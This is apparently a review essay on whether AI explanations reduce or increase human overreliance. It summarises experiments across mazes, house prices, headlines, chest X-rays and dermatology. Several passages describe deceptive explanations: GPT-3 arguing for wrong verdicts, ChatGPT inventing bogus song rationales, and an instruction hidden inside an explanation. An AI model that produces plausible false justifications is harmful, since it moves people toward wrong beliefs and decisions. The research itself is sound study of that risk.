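A study of software agents did not support the claim that comparisons are easier to read because they leave out what the reader already knows. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, explained the behaviour of an agent moving through a maze. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The researchers instead generated the policies at random.

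Participants saw the agent's position and predicted its next move from a diagram of yes-or-no questions. A complete diagram ended in moves, such as "up" or "stay put". A contrastive diagram sometimes ended in "same as Alice", where Alice was a player whose rule participants had memorised. Her rule was to go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if blocked. The main measure was response time, because the researchers expected most predictions to be correct.

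The analysis covered 51 people and excluded 36 others who had failed the practice questions. People were faster with the complete diagram than with the contrastive one when both were large, and when the complete diagram was small and the contrastive one was large. Speed did not differ reliably when the contrastive diagram was the smaller of the two. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly between the two types of diagram.

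A shorter explanation is therefore not always quicker to use. Almost everyone remembered Alice's rule when asked, but they still had to work out what she would do at that position. In the exercise study, the comparison named both options and stated the difference, so the reader had nothing to look up. The maze diagrams also showed only where the agent and Alice behaved differently, not why, so they are a poor guide to how much people learn from a comparison that explains why one choice is better.

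*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) reported more favourable results, but did not test people's decisions or understanding. In the study, 100 people saw robot routes on three maps, with seven kinds of explanation for each. They rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it, and chose the ones they preferred. The study also recorded how long they took.

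Adding a reason to the description of a move, as in "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route", raised ratings of understanding and trust. Describing only the critical points on the route, where the choice of move makes a large difference, saved time but lowered both ratings. People may have felt they understood less because they were told less, even if the omitted moves did not matter.

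These explanations also hardly read as comparisons. The software compared each move with the alternatives to find a reason, but the sentence about grid 10 leaves out the option of going south. Chen and colleagues tested something closer to a one-sided explanation with a well-chosen reason.

### Evidence without a recommendation

An AI that gives contrastive explanations still recommends a choice. Miller's "evaluative AI" instead gives evidence for and against whichever hypothesis the user picks, without recommending one. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* describes how the software may also rule out unlikely options, suggest new ones or show what favours one hypothesis over another.

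*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a version of the paper cited earlier as *From Evidence to Decision*, reports the most favourable test. In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the houses.

The software measured the evidence from each feature by comparing how common it is among houses in one price band and among all the others:

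weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature in this band ÷ probability in the other bands)

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace, but only 20% of other houses do. A fireplace counts in favour of a high price, with a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. If fireplaces were less common among high-priced houses than among the others, the weight would be negative. When all three bands are equally common, the model chooses the band with the highest total weight, so a careful reader could work out the hidden recommendation by adding up the weights for each band.

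| | Recommendation with its evidence | Same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence for all three prices, no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

For the groups without a recommendation, the first two rows show how often people happened to agree or disagree with the model.

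The fact-checking study by Si and colleagues left open whether two-sided explanations reduced overreliance by adding an argument or by removing the verdict. This study helps answer that question. Hiding the recommendation reduced overreliance by 20 percentage points, and adding evidence for the other prices made almost no further difference. But the extra evidence did reduce underreliance, from 41% to 24%. People who saw evidence without being told which price it supported often ignored it and relied on their own knowledge of houses.

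Le and colleagues used a model that was wrong half the time, which favours any method that makes people follow it less. Compared with a recommendation, evidence for all three prices reduced agreement by 20.6 points when the model was wrong and by 6.6 points when it was right. Even if everyone who avoided the wrong price had found the right one, the gains and losses would cancel out when:

6.6a = 20.6(1 − a)

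This gives a ≈ 0.76. If only half of them had found the right price, the break-even point would be about 61%. With a model that is right 80% of the time, evaluative AI would therefore lead to fewer correct decisions than recommendations would, unless people responded differently to a better model.

The evidence can also mislead people. For one high-priced house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. In a follow-up where people explained their decisions, everyone who saw this evidence chose "medium", even though they could examine each hypothesis.

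*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* found no such benefit when 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. The AI was right in 15 of the 20 cases that the experiment drew on. That accuracy is close to the upper break-even point for the house-price study, so a large improvement was unlikely even if people had responded as they did in that study.

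Participants in the evaluative AI group, who could open the evidence for and against, had an average Brier score of 0.230 (lower is better), compared with 0.173 for those who saw only the recommendation and 0.200 for those with no AI. The differences between the five groups were not significant (p = 0.15), and four decisions per person give only a rough measure of skill. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence every time. But a group that saw the same evidence automatically scored 0.185, no better than the recommendation-only group, so having to click cannot be the whole explanation for the evaluative AI group's worse score. All the groups with evidence took longer than those without it.

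In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for an effect that accuracy scores might not show. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. Some words were deliberately misleading, and the AI was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ reliably in accuracy, but people who examined evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

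Benk and Miller separated people's ability to detect a theme from the amount of evidence they needed before saying "yes". They calculated both from the hit rate H (how often people said "yes" when the theme was present) and the false-alarm rate F (how often they said "yes" when it was absent):

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. For example, one hypothetical person has 60% hits and 10% false alarms, and another has 78% hits and 22% false alarms. Their sensitivity is almost the same, at about 1.5, but their thresholds are 0.5 and 0. If the theme is present half the time, they are right in 75% and 78% of cases, but the second person raises more than twice as many false alarms. That would matter if the task were to identify suspects, because each false alarm would be a false accusation.

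People who saw a recommendation had a threshold 0.19 lower than people who had no AI. For those who also saw an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty, it was 0.34 lower than with no AI. Without a recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. A recommendation with an explanation thus changed how people decided, although their accuracy stayed about the same. The evidence that withholding the recommendation prevents this change is weaker, because 0.09 and 0.19 are close and each has a standard error of 0.06.

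The lower threshold, which Benk and Miller describe as a hidden bias, may not have been harmful in this task. People without AI had a threshold of about 1.16, so they were very reluctant to say that a theme was present and must have missed many that were. A recommendation moved the threshold closer to the neutral point of zero. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a missed theme or a false alarm does more harm.

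## Why do people follow a wrong recommendation when it comes with a reason?

People often follow wrong advice because accepting it is easier than checking it, and most explanations do not make checking much easier. This can explain why explanations fail to help, but not why they sometimes do harm. In two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, for example, one-sided explanations made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In those cases the explanation must do something more, such as persuade readers or make them trust the AI more. The evidence is fairly good for persuasion and weaker for trust.

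### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice, not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. People can solve a task themselves, check the AI's answer, or simply accept it. The first two take effort but catch mistakes. People weigh that effort against the benefit, often unconsciously, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking easier.

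A simple inequality, which the paper does not use, captures the idea. Suppose a correct answer is worth b, the AI is right with probability a, and checking would correct a share d of its mistakes. Checking is then worthwhile if its cost c is below the expected gain:

c < b × (1 − a) × d

If a correct answer pays 50 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time and checking corrects every mistake, then checking raises expected pay by 10 cents. The gain falls to 0.2 cents if a correct answer pays one cent, and to 2.5 cents if the pay stays at 50 cents but the AI is right 95% of the time. On this account, people should check less as the AI improves, even if the explanations stay the same.

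Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, estimating the calories in a photographed meal is about as hard as estimating the calories of each ingredient an AI lists and adding them up.

Five experiments with 731 people tested this account. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to pick the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. This was close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. The explanation was the AI's path to that exit, drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

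In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. In the largest mazes, showing people the path as well as the suggested exit reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. It made no reliable difference in the small and medium mazes. A small maze is easy to solve, so showing the path saves little effort.

The second experiment replaced the drawn path with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contain the same information, but the reader has to match each word to a step in the maze. People overrelied more with written directions than with the drawn path, in both medium and large mazes. This is the most direct evidence for the account, because the two explanations differed only in the effort they required. However, the comparison was not fully randomised, because the researchers recruited 170 new people for the written directions and compared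 them with people from the first experiment.

The other three experiments looked at how obvious the mistake was, how much a correct answer paid and how much people valued the explanation:

- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. A real AI could not offer this, because software that knew where the path went wrong could correct it.
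- When a correct answer paid 50 cents instead of one cent, the 114 participants overrelied less. The drawn path again reduced overreliance.
- The last experiment offered 76 people 100 credits to solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits to solve it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment until both options seemed equally attractive. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for written directions, a difference worth just under two cents.

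These results fit the account well, but mazes are an unusually favourable test of it. The stakes were low, some participants enjoyed the task, and the explanations always exposed the AI's mistakes. The account is also flexible enough to explain almost any failure after the fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues found no benefit because the reviews were too easy to judge and the explanations of the law-school questions were too hard to use. That may be right, but testing it requires measuring the effort in advance, as the experiment with credits did.

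People accepted wrong suggestions about as often with written directions as with the suggestion alone, whereas Marusich and colleagues found that a neutral paragraph raised reliance. One difference is that a list of directions contains no argument, so text may raise reliance only if it reads like a reason to believe the answer.

### Can the reader verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. On this view, it matters little whether the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning.

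They compare useful explanations to the solutions of certain problems in computer science, which are hard to find but easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a solution can take an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. A path through a maze is also easy to check. A list of the factors behind a reoffending prediction doesn't help people check whether the person will reoffend, because it only shows what influenced the software.

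Highlighted text can belong to either group. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to show who won a particular match. But if the question is whether a review is positive overall, a highlighted phrase shows only that the review contains some praise.

Some explanations can confirm an answer but not refute it. Suppose an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws a path. A valid path proves the claim, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't disprove it, because another path could exist. The reader then has to do the search that the AI was supposed to save them.

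Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of them, including the mazes, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, no explanation clearly produced this result. The pair did better than either alone in three of the 24, but they also did so when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

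Fok and Weld could see the results of the published studies they were classifying, so knowing whether an explanation had worked may have influenced their judgement about whether it enabled verification. Their claim is also almost true by definition in the extreme case, since nobody who has verified that an answer is wrong would accept it. The harder question is how often people verify an answer when they can.

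Pafla and colleagues' reading task suggests that people often do not check a recommended answer against the text, since they accepted almost half of the wrong answers with the passage in front of them. In Si and colleagues' study, access to the Wikipedia passages did not clearly cancel the effect of a misleading explanation either.

### How much of the explanation do people read?

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study trust, but found while analysing their data that participants often spent very little time on the explanations. They then explored why, so the results that follow do not come from planned tests.

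The analysis covers 283 people, who each predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw information such as grades, credits and debt, gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Three groups also saw how much each piece of information had influenced the AI's answer, shown as highlighting in the student's data, a bar chart or text. A fourth group saw no explanation.

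For some participants, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one of the explanations. Of those shown it, 87% did not comply. This suggests that few people read every explanation closely, but the instruction appeared with the easiest student. Everyone's first answer was correct and the AI had agreed with it, so people had little reason to read on. Some may also have noticed the instruction and declined to give an answer they knew was wrong.

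People took about half as long over their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account would predict this, since checking seems pointless if the AI has just confirmed the answer. So people are unlikely to catch a mistake they share with the AI. They changed their answer in only 0.68% of cases where the AI agreed with it.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the AI's 73%.

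Careless reading is probably not the main cause of overreliance. If it were, people should have made better use of the explanations they spent longer on. The second decision took about four times as long with a text explanation as with none, and 1.9 times as long with highlighting. Part of the time with text went to reading the paragraph. But people who saw text were the most likely to switch, although all three formats carried the same information.

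| Explanation | Time for the second decision, compared with no explanation | Odds of switching, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times |

The odds are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. These estimates are very imprecise, and the true figure for text could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22.

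Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73% of cases) as when it was right (77%). Readers with AI experience were more selective, switching in 51% of cases when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. The researchers did not test these subgroup differences for significance.

Reading more carefully might not have helped much here. The explanations showed which facts had influenced the AI, but even a reader who studied them closely could not verify whether the student had graduated. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on the harder cases.

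### Does the explanation itself persuade people?

If the cause is inattention or the effort of checking, people follow a wrong recommendation because they fail to use the explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether a false explanation can do more harm than the wrong answer alone.

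The 589 participants each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). They then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Some participants saw only verdicts, and others also saw explanations. Each person received both honest and deceptive feedback. The results for headlines are based on 11,780 observations.

The researchers had GPT-3 write the explanations by completing either "This is true because" or "This is false because". They generated several for each headline, used software to rank them by relevance and repetition, and checked the facts and logic themselves. Participants therefore saw fairly good examples of what the model could produce for each side.

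| Effect on belief (scale of 1 to 5) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Both further effects were statistically significant. The deceptive explanations made people's beliefs less accurate, although the verdict alone had more than twice as much effect. The effort of checking alone cannot explain this harm, because if people had ignored the explanations, their beliefs would have been as accurate as with the verdict alone.

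Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. The difference may also arise because someone who already believes a true headline cannot move their rating much further towards "definitely true", but can move it a long way in the other direction.

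To find out whether bad logic weakens an explanation, the researchers classified each one as logically valid or invalid. An explanation is valid if the verdict must be correct whenever the explanation is true. For an invented headline saying that a town has banned bicycles, "This is true because the council outlawed all two-wheeled vehicles" is valid, even if the council did no such thing. "This is true because residents complained about cyclists" is invalid, because residents could complain without the town banning bicycles.

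For false headlines, belief ratings were 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones (p = 0.02). This difference is about as large as the effect of adding an explanation to the verdict, which suggests that people respond to the content of a reason and not just to the word "because". Danry and colleagues see this as a reason to teach people to spot faulty logic.

The evidence that people noticed the bad logic in invalid explanations is weak. There were only 28 headlines, and each had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations accompanied different headlines. For true headlines, invalid explanations also went with lower ratings, by 0.31 points, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.13). If people had noticed the bad logic, the deception should have worked less well and these ratings should have been higher. The differences may therefore come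 partly from the headlines themselves.

General trust in AI does not seem to account for the extra effect of explanations. People who said they trusted AI were more influenced by a wrong verdict alone, but trust did not reliably increase the effect of adding an explanation. A tendency to think twice about intuitive answers, measured with a short test, did not reliably protect people. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated their ability to judge it.

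The experiment shows how wrong explanations can affect people when a model is instructed to defend the wrong side. An AI that is wrong by mistake may give a weaker argument, although a current model would probably argue better than GPT-3 in either case. A change in belief also may not change a decision. Someone who moves from 2.0 to 2.3 on the scale still thinks the headline is probably false and might still decide not to share it.

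Forceful language does not seem necessary to persuade people, since it did not raise reliance any further in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. If a coherent reason is enough, toning down an AI's style would not prevent people from following wrong recommendations.

### Trust and responsibility

An explanation could also work indirectly, by changing what people think of the AI. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, propose that explanations make an AI seem transparent, which leads people to see it as more competent and more responsible for the result. Someone who feels less responsible has less to lose from a mistake, and so has less reason to check the recommendation.

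In one experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw how much the car's features had contributed to the AI's answer. The AI was originally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it wrong half the time. Participants never learned whether they were right. On average, they switched from wrong to right 0.6 times and from right to wrong 1.0 times, so the AI made them slightly less accurate.

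After the task, participants rated the AI's transparency, its competence and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how strongly each rating was linked to the others and to harmful switches, which are changes from a right answer to a wrong one. Multiplying the strengths of the links in a chain gives the strength of the whole chain.

| Route from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Strength |
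|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 |
| Through responsibility attributed to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 |
| Total | 0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible. Together, these two tendencies were linked to an increase in harmful switches that outweighed the reduction.

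Trust and responsibility are a plausible account of why explanations both help and harm, but the experiment does not establish that either caused more harmful switches. The researchers randomly assigned whether people saw explanations, but only measured trust and responsibility at the end. People who had often followed the AI may have rated it as competent in order to justify having done so.

Explanations were also only weakly correlated with harmful switches (0.105), and a correlation of that size would arise fairly often by chance in a group of 200. Seeing an explanation raised perceived transparency only modestly (0.192), and multiplying 0.192 by the total in the table gives an effect of just 0.03.

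In Matschak and colleagues' study, people who found the AI transparent seem to have followed it more, whether the switch was helpful or harmful. The total link between transparency and helpful switches was 0.174, almost the same as the 0.173 for harmful ones. Matschak and colleagues nevertheless emphasise that trust and responsibility predicted harmful switches but did not reliably predict helpful ones. They conclude that explanations encourage reliance more than they help people recognise their own mistakes.

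An earlier experiment by Spillner's group, *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), provides some evidence against the idea that more trust leads to more reliance. The researchers asked 80 people whether each of ten songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest between 1980 and 1998. Participants read the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of music and gave an answer. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI, which the researchers had set up to be right half the time.

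Half of the participants also saw a bogus explanation for each prediction. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and had it write a justification. These explanations sounded reasonable but had nothing to do with how the prediction came about. Some praised a singer's delivery or an upbeat tempo. Participants had been told that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics, but none of them pointed out the contradiction.

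Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations followed the AI against their own first answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw no explanations. But the people who saw explanations reported more trust in the AI. On a scale from −2 to 2, their median score was −0.22, compared with −0.55 for the others. Only 31 people completed this trust questionnaire.

The difference between seven and ten people is far too small to show that bogus explanations reduce reliance. With groups of this size, the results are consistent with anything from a decrease of about 25 percentage points to an increase of about 10. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any AI output (70% correct versus 63%), so its members had less reason to change their answers.

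On average, people in both groups switched to the AI's answer in only 8% of disagreements, compared with 42.9% in the experiment on university students. They may have felt that their own intuition about a song was as good as the AI's. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations' plausibility, only two called them implausible, while five said that the reasons were plausible but that the AI had too little information to judge a song.

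## Do professionals respond to explanations in the same way?

Professionals also follow wrong recommendations that come with a convincing reason. Specialist knowledge seems to protect them somewhat, but it is hard to say how much. The study that reports the strongest protection used a task on which the physicians' accuracy was already low, so it could not fall much further.

Most experiments on explanations use paid online participants, who often know little about the task and risk only a small bonus. Professionals have more at stake, and they can compare the AI's reason with what they already know, which makes its advice easier to check. But they may be short of time, and much professional work involves judgements that nobody can quickly verify.

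### Screening entries for a health competition

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social benefit. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 early-stage innovations entered in the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge should go forward. One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale, which the researchers call a narrative.

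Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. On subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, they followed the AI 12 points more often with a narrative than without one. On objective criteria, which can be quantified, the narrative made no significant difference. This fits the idea that explanations do the least harm where readers can verify the answer. An evaluator can check whether an application names a pilot site, for example, but not whether the project is "promising".

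Mouse-tracking data showed a similar split. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, people who engaged more deeply with the recommendation overrode it more often, especially if they were given a narrative. When the grounds were subjective, people who engaged more deeply agreed with it more often. The researchers did not control how deeply people engaged, so engagement may not have caused either pattern.

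These effects were consistent across experts and non-experts, which suggests that expertise did not protect people from the narratives. However, the three groups had only about 24 experts each (72 in total), too few to rule out a moderate difference.

### What counts as a mistake when nobody knows the answer?

No one could know at the time which of the 48 projects would succeed, so the researchers compared each decision with the judgement of an independent panel. The panel had four human experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), an article by a consultancy. A false negative is an entry that the evaluator rejected but the panel would have advanced, and a false positive is the reverse. Both therefore measure disagreement with the panel rather than how the projects later turned out.

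Total accuracy can hide a shift from one type to the other, as it can with overreliance and underreliance. Take an invented case of 100 entries, of which the panel would advance 40:

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 10 | 18 |
| False positives | 20 | 12 |
| All mistakes | 30 | 30 |

With the narrative, the competition loses eight more entries that the panel considered worth pursuing. This may matter more than keeping out eight weak entries, because a weak entry can still be removed in a later round, but a good entry that has been rejected won't be considered again.

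### Two versions of the result

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper based on 3,002 decisions, is the researchers' most recent version of the study. People with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, especially its rejections. They agreed more when a narrative was persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but people given narratives complied more without deciding better than those given recommendations alone. Lane and colleagues also warn that narratives may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

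Press coverage of a newer version is less favourable to narratives. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that only recommendations without narratives improved decision quality. Narratives made people follow recommendations to reject disproportionately often and substantially increased false negatives. Okoone's article adds that false positives fell.

The two versions agree that adding a narrative did not help, but they disagree about whether people with narratives still did better than people with no AI. Both describe 228 evaluators and about the same set of entries, so the disagreement more likely comes from a change in the analysis than from new data. This suggests that any advantage over unaided screening was small or depended on how the researchers measured quality. The claim that narratives cancelled the benefit of the AI is also less certain than the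 claim that they did not help, because it comes from second-hand reports.

Okoone's figures also suggest that the narratives did not raise compliance with every kind of recommendation. Evaluators without AI made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time, compared with roughly 75% in both groups that saw its recommendations. If evaluators who saw narratives followed more of GPT-4's recommendations to reject but agreed with it about as often overall, they must have followed fewer of its recommendations to pass, unless the difference is too small to show in rounded figures.

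Wright calls all 228 evaluators experienced, although about two-thirds were community screeners. The experiment is therefore a good test of how people screen real entries, but only partly a test of how experts do.

### Clinicians and a biased AI

Regulators have suggested explanations as a safeguard against biased AI, because a doctor who sees that a model relies on something irrelevant can ignore its answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine short descriptions of patients. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's predictions with or without explanations, which highlighted parts of an image. The results are based on more than 450 clinicians, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*.

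Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used an ordinary AI with explanations, but fell considerably when they used deliberately biased models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' explanations made the problem plain by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw these explanations still did not regain the lost accuracy.

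This failure differs from the one in the innovation study. A highlighted area contains no argument that could persuade anyone, but it works as a warning only if the reader knows which area the model should have used and concludes from the mismatch that the answer is unreliable. Medical training covers how to read scans but doesn't teach people to diagnose faults in software.

Highlighting may also add little when the AI works well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, which colours the areas that influenced the prediction most. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

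### Text and heat maps in chest X-rays

Written explanations seem to carry a greater risk of overreliance. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 cases, 20 per condition: the AI's finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The AI was right in 70% of cases. The written explanations came from a model trained on real radiology reports, so they had a radiologist's vocabulary and hedging.

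Text alone led to significant overreliance. Adding a heat map to the text reduced it, and the combination was the most useful explanation type. This may be because a doctor can notice when the text and the highlighted area don't match.

Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation could be largely accurate even if the AI's finding was wrong, since a model can describe a real shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Accurate explanations helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. In one case the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and participants tended to agree because the explanation was good. Poor explanations helped people notice some wrong findings but also made them doubt some right ones.

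### The public, medical students and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) compared lay people with physicians. The 623 lay participants looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the photographs. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. One of the four groups saw nothing else, one also saw a heat map, one also saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and one also saw a paragraph from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

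| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Paragraph | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The paragraph had the largest effect in both directions. In one case, the AI had classified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which is a recognised warning sign of melanoma and sounded plausible to someone without medical training.

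Compared with the prediction alone, the paragraph raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. These effects cancel out when the AI is right about 58% of the time (4.8a = 6.5(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy). If the AI were right more often than that, people would make more correct decisions with the paragraph, provided they responded to it in the same way. The AI in this experiment was right about 83% of the time, and the paragraph group improved by 7.7 points overall, compared with 4.8 for the prediction-only group, although the overall differences between explanation types were not significant.

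The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of various skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The prediction alone raised accuracy the most (25.8 points) and the paragraph the least (17.7), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

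Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors because they could check its reasons against their own knowledge. They may be right, but the result does not clearly show this. The physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so they could lose at most 11.5 points, whereas the lay participants started at about 70%. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have followed bad advice without losing accuracy.

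The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students to compare levels of training. They called a participant "deferential" if the participant was correct only when the AI was. Students were more likely than physicians to be deferential (p = 0.037), and so were people with less expertise in skin disease (p = 0.005). This is the study's best evidence that expertise protects people from relying too much on the AI, but the measure has a similar weakness. Someone who ignored the AI completely would still count as deferential if they could not diagnose the few difficult cases that it got wrong.

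The physicians' protection also seemed to depend on when they saw the AI's output. Half of the conditions asked people to decide before seeing it, and the other half showed it first. With the paragraph explanation, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the output came first, the largest increase for any explanation. Each combination of explanation and order had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to roughly four people.

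One benefit of the paragraphs was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), which could help them decide when to refer a patient to a specialist. Among lay people, the paragraphs weakened this match when the AI was wrong.

### Radiologists and other doctors

In an experiment published in 2024 by the Radiological Society of North America, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared 132 radiologists with 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right about six of them. Some participants saw a box around the area that supported the AI's diagnosis, and others saw a typical X-ray of the same disease for comparison.

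| Explanation | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The difference was significant only when the AI was right. When the AI gave six correct answers out of eight, doctors made about 75% correct diagnoses with the boxes and about 70% with the examples. They also accepted advice with a box more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers interpret as trusting the advice without checking it. Each doctor saw only two wrong recommendations, so the small difference in the last column does not prove that the boxes were safe.

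When the AI was right, the boxes helped radiologists only if its stated confidence was low, and helped other doctors only if it was high. Perhaps radiologists did not need a box in clear cases, while the other doctors needed to see high confidence before they would act on one. Radiologists also distinguished more sharply between correct and incorrect advice when they rated its usefulness, so they probably recognised more of the errors.

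Most participants were still in training, including many of the radiologists. Experienced specialists might have done better when the advice was wrong. The experiment also had no group that received only the recommendation, so it can only compare the two formats with each other.

### Comparing possible diagnoses

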